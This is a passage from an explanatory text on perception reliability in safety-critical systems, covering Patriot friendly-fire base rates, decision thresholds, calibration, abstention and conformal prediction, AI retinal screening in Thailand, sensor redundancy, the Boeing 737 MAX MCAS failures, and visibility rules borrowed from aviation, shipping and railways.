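The number of sorties also understates the number of chances for error. One flight may pass several batteries, and each tracks the aircraft separately and may classify it again as it climbs, turns or descends. UPI (2003) reported that a Patriot can handle between 90 and 125 tracks at once. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If each of 60 batteries observed each of 41,000 sorties once, there would be 2.46 million observations. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per observation, the batteries would produce about 2,460 false targets. The rate would have to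 be below 1 in 2.46 million for the expected number of false targets to be less than one.

That sum is too high, because no battery covers every flight and a system that misidentifies an aircraft once is likely to do so again when it looks at the same aircraft. The true number of independent chances is between the two counts. Anyone who quotes a false alarm rate therefore has to say whether it is per flight, per track or per hour.

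Planners can reduce the risk of firing on friendly aircraft without changing the classifier. McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that they can't keep friendly aircraft out of range, because the mission requires them to fly there. But the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. An aircraft inside one is much more likely to be friendly than one elsewhere, so a crew should demand stronger evidence before firing at it. The Tornado was returning at the published speed and height, but whoever wrote the procedure may not have considered where the batteries were.

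### How sure is sure enough

Let P be the probability that a particular object is a real target. Acting against a harmless object has a cost C_FP, for a false positive. Failing to act against a real target has a cost C_FN, for a false negative. The expected cost of acting is (1 − P)·C_FP and the expected cost of holding back is P·C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − P)·C_FP < P·C_FN

which rearranges to

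P > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a wrong action is 50 times worse than a missed one, acting is justified only when the identification has at least a 50/51, or about 98%, chance of being correct. In the Patriot illustration, identifications are that reliable on average only when the false alarm rate falls to about 1 in 223,000 sorties.

Other tasks have very different thresholds. If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times worse than stopping for nothing, a delivery robot should stop whenever the probability of a person exceeds 0.1%. Eye screening can also tolerate false alarms. Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, go blind within five years. A needless referral means an extra trip and appointment. A PPV of 51% is therefore reasonable for sending someone to an eye doctor, though it would be indefensible for a missile battery.

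C_FN should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If an interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile, C_FN is 80% of the damage the missile would be expected to cause. If the missile is heading for empty desert, C_FN is close to zero and the threshold for firing approaches 100%. This is why it made sense to let the six Iraqi missiles fall even though the batteries had identified them correctly.

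Whether the ratio should be 50 or 5 is a judgement about how much one kind of harm matters compared with another, and sensor data can't settle it. Someone with the authority to make that judgement should do so in advance, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Self-defence complicates the judgement, because a crew that believes a missile is coming straight for its own radar will count its own lives in C_FN, which lowers the threshold. In the Tornado's case, the evidence for that belief was particularly weak.

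### Why a confidence score will not do

The threshold works only if P is a real probability. Acting whenever a classifier's confidence score exceeds 98% is safe only if the score is calibrated, meaning that the classifier correctly identifies about 98% of the objects to which it gives a score of 0.98.

Suppose the system gives 1,000 tracks a score of 0.98, but only 900 of them are missiles. Firing at all of them means 100 wrong shots at a loss of 50 each, or 5,000 in total. Holding fire means 900 missed missiles at a loss of 1 each, or 900 in total. Following the rule and firing therefore produces more than five times the loss of holding fire. If the score were calibrated, 980 of the tracks would be missiles, so firing would lose 1,000 and holding fire would lose 980. The two losses should be nearly equal at the threshold.

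Rare targets make miscalibration especially likely. Engineers often train a classifier on a balanced set, half targets and half harmless objects, because it would learn little from a set with only nine missiles. If its scores are perfectly calibrated for the balanced set, where the prior odds are even, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the object is a target. Over Iraq the prior odds were about 1 to 4,600, so the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 46, or a probability of about 2%.

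Engineers can make this correction with Bayes' rule if they know the real mix of targets and harmless objects and if each looks the same as it did in training. But the classifier would need a score of about 0.999996 on the balanced set to reach 98% over Iraq. Few teams have enough data to check whether a score that extreme is calibrated.

Calibration, like a detection rate, can be right on average but wrong in fog, so engineers have to check it in each condition. Where the scores are consistently too high or too low, engineers can fit a correction to fresh labelled data from that condition, since a correction fitted in clear weather won't help in fog.

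Hospitals have begun to make this kind of adjustment on site. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 screening sites in London, in which software processed mammograms without affecting patients' care. The researchers monitored how many women the software would have recalled for further tests and adjusted its threshold to suit local conditions. The recall rate is a practical warning sign because hospitals can measure it quickly, but they have to wait for diagnoses to learn whether the software is recalling the right women.

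### Leaving a case undecided

The threshold rule covers only two options, acting or dismissing the object. When the evidence is too weak, the system can often abstain, which means declining to classify or act, and then look again or ask someone. Abstaining also has drawbacks, such as delay.

Suppose a wrong shot costs 50 and a missed missile costs 20, so that the threshold is 71%. A crew with a track at 90% should fire if those are the only options, because firing has an expected cost of 5 and holding fire a cost of 18. Now suppose that another twenty seconds of tracking would settle what the object is, at a cost of 2 because a later interception is less likely to work. Waiting is better than either. In general, if abstaining costs A and resolves the question, the system should

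- act if P is above 1 − A/C_FP, here 96%
- dismiss the object if P is below A/C_FN, here 10%
- abstain in between.

The middle band narrows as the penalty for abstaining rises, and in this example it disappears at a penalty of about 14. It also narrows if a second look may not resolve the identification. In the Tornado's case it probably would have, because the Ministry of Defence found that if the crew had delayed, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, reports that the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified.

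A system that abstains more often makes fewer mistakes on the cases it does answer. The share it answers is called its coverage. Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, an error rate of 5%. If it declines the 200 images it is least sure about, its coverage falls to 80%, and it may get 16 of the remaining 800 wrong, or 2%. If it declines 400, its coverage falls to 60%, and it may get 3 of 600 wrong, or 0.5%. The improvement depends on the classifier being least sure about the images it gets wrong. If it is confidently wrong about something unfamiliar, it will still give that wrong answer while declining other images it would have gotten right.

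Designers of commercial products have made this trade-off quite differently. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* compares two retinal screening systems on the same 1,716 patients. One of them, IDx-DR, could not analyse the images of 438 patients, and others lacked the photographs it required, so it gave results for 66.7% of the patients. The other system scored all 1,618 patients who had any images. It advised excluding some eyes of 120 patients because of poor image quality, but scored them anyway. The clinic must then decide whether to use those scores, and a busy clinic may overlook the advice.

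Published accuracy figures can hide the trade-off between accuracy and how often a system answers. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies of retinal screening left ungradable images out of their results. Such results measure accuracy only when the system gives an answer, so anyone comparing two systems also needs to know how often each one answers.

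### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing when to abstain so that the error rate stays below a limit set in advance, such as 5%. It works with any classifier and doesn't require calibrated scores.

1. Engineers set aside 999 labelled cases that they did not use in training.
2. For each case they compute how badly the classifier did, as 1 minus the score it gave to the correct label. A confident correct answer gets a number near 0, and a confident wrong one gets a number near 1.
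3. They sort the 999 numbers and take the 950th smallest as the cut-off. With n cases and an allowed error of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which here is 1,000 × 0.95.
4. For a new case, the system computes 1 minus the score for every possible label, and keeps each label for which the result is no larger than the cut-off.
5. If one label is left, the system can act on it. If several are left, or none, it abstains.

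If the 950th number is 0.70, the system keeps every label with a score of at least 0.30. For the person crouching by the kerb, "person" scored 0.40, so the planner now receives that label along with "litter bin" and can leave enough room.

The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same conditions as the 999 old ones. Its number is then equally likely to occupy any of the 1,000 positions in the combined sorted list, so it has a 950 in 1,000 chance of falling at or below the cut-off. When it does, the correct label is among those the system keeps. Ties can only raise the probability. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference.

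The 95% is an average over all cases, so a system can reach it while failing on every rare case. In a sky with 9 missiles and 41,000 friendly sorties, a system that never kept the label "missile" would still include the correct label 99.98% of the time. Engineers can avoid this by setting a separate cut-off for each label, but then they need calibration cases for each. Limiting the error on missiles to 5% requires at least 19 missile cases, and the whole war in Iraq had nine engagements. Limiting the error on friendly aircraft to 1 in 41,000 requires at least 40,999 friendly flights. With fewer cases, the formula in step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the system has to keep every label and abstain every time.

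The 95% guarantee applies to all cases, including those where the system abstains, so more than 5% of its actions can be wrong. Suppose the system narrows the answer to one label in 600 of 1,000 cases and abstains in the other 400. All 50 errors that the guarantee allows could fall among the 600, making 8.3% of its actions wrong.

Degraded sensing breaks the guarantee because the new cases no longer come from the same conditions as the old ones. Suppose the engineers collected their 999 cases on clear evenings, when the correct label's number exceeded 0.70 only 5% of the time. In fog it might do so 30% of the time. The system would then leave out the correct label in 30% of cases, and none of the five steps would reveal it. If fog spreads the scores evenly over several labels, the system will abstain more often, which is fairly harmless. It is dangerous if the classifier stays confident in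 a wrong label, for example by giving "litter bin" 0.90.

Engineers can repair this in several ways. They can collect a separate calibration set in fog, but like a separate detection threshold, it helps only if the robot can tell when it is in fog. They can use the highest cut-off from all the conditions they have tested, which preserves the 95% in each but makes the robot abstain more often on clear evenings too. They can give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble current conditions, if they can estimate the resemblance and already have some similar cases. Or the system can raise its cut-off whenever it makes too many errors, but this requires it to find out soon afterwards whether it was right, and a delivery robot that has rolled past a grey shape rarely finds out what it was.

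### What abstention cost in Thai eye clinics

Eye clinics have tried a simpler form of abstention, in which the software rejects any photograph below a set quality. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tested its screening software there. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could give a result in under ten minutes, and its accuracy in the laboratory was above 90%, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review.

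Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Google had trained the software on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones to keep its results accurate. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The MIT Technology Review article reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede, the Google researcher who led the fieldwork, mentions blurs and dark areas that might hide the features the software needed.

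The system referred patients whose images it rejected, so they had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was a burden for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses grew frustrated when the software rejected images in which they saw no sign of disease, and some spent time retaking or editing them. The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections added to the delay. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. and a clinic that screened only ten people in its first two hours.

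The nurses' impression was probably right for most patients but not all. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% again had ungradable images. Clearing everyone with an ungradable image would therefore miss real disease, while referring them all would send many people on an unnecessary trip. Referral also helps only the patients who attend. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a trial in Rwanda in which only 51.5% of patients attended their referral even when they got their results immediately, compared with 39.6% when they got delayed results from human graders.

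During the Thai study, Google changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records and referred only patients who needed it. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a hospital programme in which an ophthalmologist similarly looks at the rejected images and decides whether the patient must come in. This makes abstention much less burdensome for patients, but it uses specialists' time, which Thailand lacked.

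The evidence on accuracy was good. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues tested the software on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between December 2018 and March 2020 (*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, 2022). It detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a precaution. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, whether for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

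Better photography helps only up to a point. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* cites one clinic that used fabric to keep out stray light. It also cites a study in which a trained technician took every picture in a dark room, yet only 69% were good enough to analyse. In the Indian programme, staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed.

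The software rejected 20.9% of the 4,537 photographs that Brant and colleagues sampled, while specialists rejected 13.1%. Specialists could therefore read at least 351 photographs that the software rejected. Google had set the quality threshold high to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and Brant and colleagues say each institution could in principle choose its own. The software referred all 146 patients with severe cases in the sample, for one reason or another. The sample included only images on which three specialists had agreed, which probably left out some of the hardest. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% from younger ones, so older patients were more than twice as likely to get a referral instead of a result.

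## Closing the gap with more sensors or a smaller task

If a system's sensing falls short, its operator can add or improve sensors, restrict where, when and how fast the system works, redesign the task so it no longer needs the missing perception, or decide not to deploy. Many deployments combine several of these.

The delivery robot detects a car at 40 metres on a clear evening, but needs about 55 metres to cross a side road where cars travel at 30 miles per hour. A longer-range radar might close the gap and let the robot keep its whole route, but the operator would have to buy one for every robot and measure detection again with it. Better software can also help. Gadd describes networks that convert images taken at night or in a blizzard into a standard appearance that other software handles better. These networks can't recover a scooter that left no trace in the original image.

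Restricting the task is usually cheaper and quicker than adding sensors. If the robot crosses only roads with a speed limit of 20 miles per hour, it needs to detect cars travelling at that speed from 37 metres, which it can do. But the operator then relies on drivers obeying the limit, and a car doing 22 miles per hour leaves no margin.

The operator could instead choose a route with no side roads, or ask customers to collect their meals from the near corner. Driverless metros have taken this approach since the 1980s by running on enclosed track, often with doors along the platform edge, so the train has little need to detect people on the rails. Similarly, an IT department can give a software agent a password that opens only test databases, so the agent never has to tell them from live ones. Removing a decision is often the most dependable remedy because it doesn't rely on anyone having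 measured the sensors correctly. However, fences and separate tracks are expensive, and someone has to maintain them.

Not deploying makes sense when nobody has measured the condition, or when the necessary restrictions would leave little of the task and waiting does little harm. In fog the robot detects cars at 8 metres, which is enough only if they are moving at about 4 miles per hour, so the operator should cancel any order that involves crossing a road.

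### What a second sensor buys

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of objects, and the robot stops if either detects one. The robot fails to stop only when both sensors miss the same object. If their misses are independent, this happens for 0.01% of objects (0.01 × 0.01), a hundredth of the rate with one sensor.

Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that defeats both, such as clean glass. Both sensors then miss the same 0.1% of objects. Each also misses another 0.9% independently, and these misses coincide for 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%, of objects. Together the sensors miss about 0.11%, nearly eleven times the 0.01% they would miss if all their misses were independent. A third sensor with the same weakness hardly helps, because all three still miss the 0.1%.

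| Sensors, each missing 1% | All misses independent | A tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

Two sensors can also fail together because the same weather makes both worse. Suppose fog is present for 1% of approaches, and each sensor misses half of all objects in fog and about 0.5% the rest of the time. Each sensor's overall miss rate is then about 1%. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss a quarter of objects in fog, which brings the overall joint miss rate to about 0.25%, 25 times the result of multiplying the two averages. Replacing one sensor with a radar that also misses 1% of objects overall, but at the same rate in all weather, lowers the joint miss rate to 0.01% overall and from 25% to 0.5% in fog.

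Running a second neural network on the same task may add surprisingly little. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. For two detectors with miss rate p and correlation ρ,

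chance that both miss = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

With p at 1% and ρ at 0.60, both networks would miss 0.6% of the time, so the second network would remove only two-fifths of the misses. Gottschalk and colleagues could train the networks until their errors were uncorrelated on average, but this made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, to imitate different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently but did not make their errors independent. The experiments used small academic image sets, so 0.60 isn't an estimate for cars, but it does show that training two networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

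Independence also determines how much testing a system needs. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 million decisions, engineers need about 300 million test decisions without a failure. If two subsystems fail independently, each has to fail less than once in 10,000 decisions. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, about 37,000 failure-free decisions for each subsystem would then be enough. This smaller number is not enough if the engineers merely assume independence.

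One way to make sensors more independent is to keep their software separate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) objects to the usual practice of merging camera, radar and lidar data into a single world model, because the car's sensors then overlap without being independent. It proposes separate channels, such as one that uses only radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. A bug in the merging software would then no longer make all the sensor data unusable, although heavy rain still might.

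Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the causes of bad sensor data into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. An engineer can use the categories to look for causes that affect several sensors at once. For example, a knock to a roof rack may shift the camera and the lidar together, and a faulty update may corrupt the timestamps of both. Possenti and colleagues have also released software that inserts 94 kinds of fault into recorded camera, lidar and radar data. They point out that public datasets of driving in adverse conditions focus mostly on weather and contain few hardware or calibration faults, so a system can do well on them without being tested for those faults.

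The miss rates above also depend on the robot stopping when either sensor reports something. If each sensor wrongly reports 1% of harmless objects, this rule raises the false alarm rate to nearly 2%. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts false alarms to 0.01% but raises misses to nearly 2%. Three independent sensors with a majority vote would reduce both errors to about 0.03%.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

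The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose that measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow, but an automatic function called MCAS used only one. Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Human crews flew both aircraft, and MCAS did not use machine learning.

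Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some unusual manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall. When the angle of attack was high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022), the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, describes how a wrong sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down in level flight. The pilots corrected this with a switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later. Repeated commands moved the stabiliser so far that the pilots could no longer counter it with the control column alone.

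The sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The aircraft's computers can detect a broken electrical circuit in a sensor and mark its data as invalid, but they could not detect a bent or miscalibrated vane, so they passed on its false readings as valid. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had also assumed pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

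Boeing changed both the sensing and the function that relied on it:

- The software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and can move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees.
- A separate limit stops it before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column alone.
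- A warning that the sensors disagree, which had worked only on aircraft with an optional display, is now standard.

The second and third changes make the task smaller and would limit the damage even if both sensors were wrong. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which, so the software has to switch MCAS off. Boeing could accept this because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, but a driverless car whose camera and radar disagree can't switch off perception and keep driving.

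Boeing also had to choose how much disagreement between the two sensors to tolerate. Air flows differently past the two sides of the nose in normal flight, so a limit tighter than 5.5 degrees could disable MCAS when nothing was wrong. The redesigned MCAS still relies on a single sensor when the aircraft's computers detect a broken circuit in the other. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because that failure could cause only one limited command.

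But sensors don't always fail independently. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed near Perpignan, killing all seven people aboard. Someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding its three angle-of-attack sensors, and Flight Safety Foundation reports that water entered at least two of them and froze in flight. Code7700, a website for pilots that quotes the French investigation, gives their frozen readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both were plausible for cruising flight, and the crew didn't notice. A comparison with a 5.5-degree limit would not have flagged this pair, and in a majority vote the two frozen sensors would have outvoted a working third.

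European regulators made a third source of angle-of-attack data a condition of the MAX's return, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up*. Boeing used software rather than another vane. The software derives the angle from five other aircraft parameters and continuously compares the result with the vanes. It has a better chance than a third vane of catching two vanes that freeze together, since its estimate doesn't depend on a vane.

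Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five monitors that check whether each vane behaves as expected. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high value as the aircraft lifts off, and one hit by a bird may jam at a high angle and lose its heating current. The software blocks or replaces the bad data and tells the pilots which side has failed. Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and said that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the manufacturer's own test on past failures.

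The FAA required the improved system before it approved the 737-10, the largest MAX, on 20 October 2026, as Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026) reports. Under the law set out in Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the rest of the MAX fleet may not fly without the improved system or an equivalent once three years have passed since that approval. The deadline is therefore October 2029, almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

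### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar and radar

Tesla began removing radar from its new cars in 2021 and relies on cameras for automated driving. Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar. Both companies need cameras to read signs and traffic lights, so they disagree only about whether the other sensors are worth having.

Cameras are cheap, and a manufacturer that fits the same ones to every car can collect examples of rare situations from millions of vehicles. The price advantage of cameras over lidar has shrunk, though. Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, said in late 2024 that its next model for ordinary cars would cost less than $200. Buying one for each of a million cars would still cost up to $200 million, before wiring, calibration and testing.

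In August 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued instead that lidar and radar reduce safety because a car can't determine which sensor is right when they disagree with its cameras. Such disagreement is a real problem. Radar can react to irrelevant metal objects, as *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) notes, and a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle will brake for more false alarms.

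Bayes' rule can settle such disagreements. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a pedestrian is ahead. The radar, which detects 99% of pedestrians and has a false alarm rate of 1%, reports one, but the camera does not. In clear weather the camera misses only 0.5% of pedestrians, so the chance that one is there falls to about 0.05%. In fog the camera misses half of them, so the chance is about 5%. If the car uses the same 0.1% threshold for braking as the delivery robot, it should brake in fog but not in clear weather. Removing the radar would end the disagreement, but the car would then miss half of the pedestrians in fog. To do this calculation, the car must know that it is in fog and have error rates for both sensors measured in fog.

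Musk also claimed that conflicting sensors were why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Waymo began offering the public freeway trips that November.

A stronger objection to extra sensors is that they can hide a fault. Possenti and colleagues note that combining sensors can compensate for a degraded one without identifying it. In the Virginia Tech tests, one car braked correctly every time with its radar covered and never warned that anything was wrong. A driver would not have known that the car was relying on its camera alone, and so would have had no reason to get the radar repaired.

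Fog and glare are the best reasons for adding a different kind of sensor. A camera has to estimate distance from the geometry of the image, while lidar and radar measure it directly. Lidar provides its own light, so it works in darkness, and radar is largely unaffected by fog. Extra cameras pointing the same way offer less protection, because they all face the same low sun.

A lidar's errors are only partly independent of a camera's. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both sensors but argues that they cause different errors. The camera may miss an object, while particles in the air may make the lidar detect one that isn't there. But rain also shortens a lidar's range, so both sensors can miss the same car, and radar is a better complement to a camera in bad weather.

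A camera-only car can still be safe in fog if it slows down to match what it can see, as a careful human driver does. Extra sensors would then let it drive faster or in more kinds of weather. This works only if the car notices the fog, and US regulators are examining whether Tesla's cars do. Comparing the two companies' crash rates can't settle the dispute, because their cars also differ in software, maps and routes. A fair test would be to drive the same car on the same foggy roads with and without its lidar and radar. Without that evidence, the case for cameras alone is reasonable for clear conditions but weak for a car that must keep its speed in fog.

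### Working out how many sensors the task needs

How many sensors a car needs also depends on what it has to do after one fails. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, propose deriving the equipment from the operational design domain. Their method starts with what the car must be able to do in each condition, such as rain or fog. It then removes or weakens one component at a time and checks whether enough capability remains, overall and in each direction around the car. It compares costs only among the designs that pass.

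Ferreira and Fallahi tried this approach on a hypothetical driverless car with eight sensors. The car passed every check of its overall capability but failed six checks of capability in a particular direction. The worst result was for estimating the relative speed of objects ahead after the radar failed in city fog. The same car passed every check when they assumed that it would stop safely after a camera, lidar or radar failure instead of continuing its trip, because stopping requires less spare equipment than finishing the trip. Under two of the policies that passed, the car did not even need its rear camera.

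All the inputs were invented, including how much fog weakens each sensor, so the result doesn't show that any real car can do without a camera. The cost model also leaves out towing and stranded passengers, which makes stopping look better than it would be. The method is still useful because an operator who wants fewer sensors has to state in which conditions the car will stop and how often stopping is acceptable. Designers can otherwise make that choice by accident.

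### How older industries tie permission to visibility

Aviation, shipping and railways have long had rules for continuing to operate when people can't see well or equipment has failed. The table shows who applies each rule and what they give up by doing so.

| Situation | Who decides | Measurement | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing in fog | The regulator sets the limits; the captain decides whether to land | Visibility along the runway, and whether the pilot can see the lights or runway | Landing at that airport |
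| Departing with broken equipment | The regulator approves a list; the captain can still refuse | Whether each item on the list works | Routes or weather that need the missing item |
| Sailing in fog | The ship's master or officer of the watch | Visibility by eye, helped by radar | Speed and right of way |
| Passing a failed railway signal | The signaller permits it; the driver chooses the speed | How far the driver can see along the track | Speed and the number of trains |

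A pilot landing in cloud follows radio signals down to a decision height and must climb away if neither the runway nor its lights are visible from there. Before reaching that height, the crew compares the reported runway visual range with the limit for the approach. Instruments beside the runway measure this range, which is the distance at which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's lights or markings.

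The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, divides these landings into three categories. Category I requires a decision height of at least 200 feet and a runway visual range of at least 550 metres. Category II allows a decision height down to 100 feet and a visual range down to 300 metres. Category III covers anything lower, including landings with no decision height. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft is about 16 seconds from the runway at 200 feet and 8 seconds at 100 feet, so a lower decision height gives the pilot less time to look and leaves more of the landing to the equipment.

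Category II normally requires more capable guidance and a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground precisely. Category III usually requires an automatic landing system. A "fail-passive" system leaves the aircraft stable after a fault so that the pilot can take over, while a "fail-operational" system can complete the landing after a single fault. Landing without a decision height requires a fail-operational system. The regulator also has to approve the airline, its crew training and the runway equipment. If something on the aircraft fails during the flight, the crew applies the limits of a less demanding category, and diverts if the fog is too thick for that. In Europe, the crew may not descend below 1,000 feet above the airport when the reported visual range is under their limit.

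Minimum equipment lists apply the same approach before departure. The manufacturer proposes a master list of items that may be out of order, and the regulator approves it. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter but not looser. Each entry gives the number of units that must work, any conditions, and a deadline for repair. An airliner may be able to leave with a broken weather radar if no thunderstorms are expected along its route. After the MAX crashes, US regulators tightened the conditions under which a MAX may depart with certain systems out of order, in a directive published by the Department of Transportation.

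Rule 6 of the 1972 international collision regulations requires every ship to keep to a speed at which it can avoid a collision and stop within an appropriate distance. The regulations set no visibility limit in metres. Officers must instead consider visibility, traffic, stopping distance and the limitations of their radar, which may miss small boats and ice. Rule 7 warns them against drawing conclusions from scanty radar information. In restricted visibility, Rule 19 requires a powered vessel to have its engines ready for immediate manoeuvre. If its crew hears a fog signal from ahead, they must slow to the minimum speed at which they can still steer, unless they have ruled out a risk of collision. The usual rules about which vessel gives way apply only between vessels that can see each other, so when fog hides two vessels from each other, neither can count on the other to move.

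A train usually needs more distance to stop than its driver can see. Signals allow higher speeds because equipment along the line detects the train ahead. Many railways pass a small current through the rails, and a train's wheels short-circuit it, which marks that stretch as occupied. A power failure, which is a common fault, also marks the stretch as occupied and turns the signal red, so trains stop. However, rust or leaves on the rails can occasionally prevent the equipment from detecting a train.

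When a signal is stuck at red, the signaller can let the driver pass it at a speed that allows a stop short of any obstruction. US regulations define "restricted speed" as one at which the train can stop within half the driver's range of vision, up to 20 miles per hour. Half the range leaves room for another train approaching under the same rule. Suppose the driver can see 120 metres around a bend, the brakes take 2 seconds to act, and the train slows at 0.5 m/s². It has to stop within 60 metres:

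2v + v² = 60, so v = −1 + √61 ≈ 6.8 m/s

The train can therefore go at about 15 miles per hour.

### Applying these rules to learned perception

Operators of driverless cars and robots can adopt much of this by setting a limit before the trip, measuring the condition with an instrument that isn't part of the system under test, and stating in advance what the system must give up. As in aviation, a regulator or safety officer who won't lose money when a fleet stops should set the limits, and the dispatcher with a queue of orders should only be able to make them stricter. Military planners similarly limit the area and time in which a weapon may search for targets.

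A visibility measure designed for pilots is harder to apply to a neural network. Runway visual range works because it measures how far a human eye can see lights and markings. A neural network's detection range also depends on the object, the background and the training data. In light fog, it may detect a car at 100 metres but a person in a grey coat at only 30. It may also miss clean glass when visibility is 10 kilometres, and a visibility meter would give no warning of this. Engineers can still use the meter to set a speed limit in fog, but they first have to measure how far the network detects each important kind of object at each reading, and repeat the measurements after a software update.

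Equipment lists have a similar weakness. Mechanics can usually tell whether a weather radar works, but a network whose detection rate for cyclists at dusk has fallen from 99% to 97% still runs and may show no sign that anything has changed. An operator can write useful entries for the hardware, such as no driving after dark if one headlight or the front lidar is out. For the network, the entry would have to be a test with a pass mark, such as a fixed set of recorded dusk scenes that every new version has to pass before the fleet uses it.

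The railway rule also relies on a backup that is independent of the track equipment. When the equipment fails, the driver looks out of the window. By contrast, a remote operator who takes over a robot in fog sees the street through the robot's own cameras. The operator may interpret the image better than the software does, but fog on the lens affects both.

Fog also varies more along a road than along a runway. A weather station may report 500 metres of visibility while a car two miles away enters a fog bank where visibility is 40 metres. To keep to a visibility limit between stations, the car must therefore measure the conditions around it as it drives.

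## Detecting during operation that sensing has degraded

When a car drives into fog, its degradation monitor must detect the loss of sensing range in time for the car to slow down or alert a driver. Often the monitor has to use data from the same sensor that has degraded.

### What each kind of monitor misses

Sensor health checks test the equipment itself by confirming that images keep arriving on time, that voltages and temperatures are normal, and that readings are physically possible. These checks catch a loose cable or an overheated lidar, but they miss a sensor that works normally while sending misleading data, such as the miscalibrated vane on the Lion Air flight. For a software agent, the equivalent check confirms that a database answered a query, but the answer may still be a day old.

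Checks on operating conditions compare the surroundings with the design domain. The delivery robot can compare the time, its position and the weather report with a list of permitted values. Engineers can write these checks as explicit rules, which makes them easier to certify, as Dario and colleagues point out. But the rules cover only conditions that someone thought to list and the robot can measure, so they would not flag a clean glass shelter on a mild, dry evening.

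Other monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. A simple one measures properties such as image brightness and flags values that were rare in training. More elaborate ones use a second network, trained to reconstruct normal images, and flag the images it reconstructs badly. These monitors can react to conditions nobody listed in advance, but they still miss errors on familiar-looking images and needlessly reject some unusual ones.

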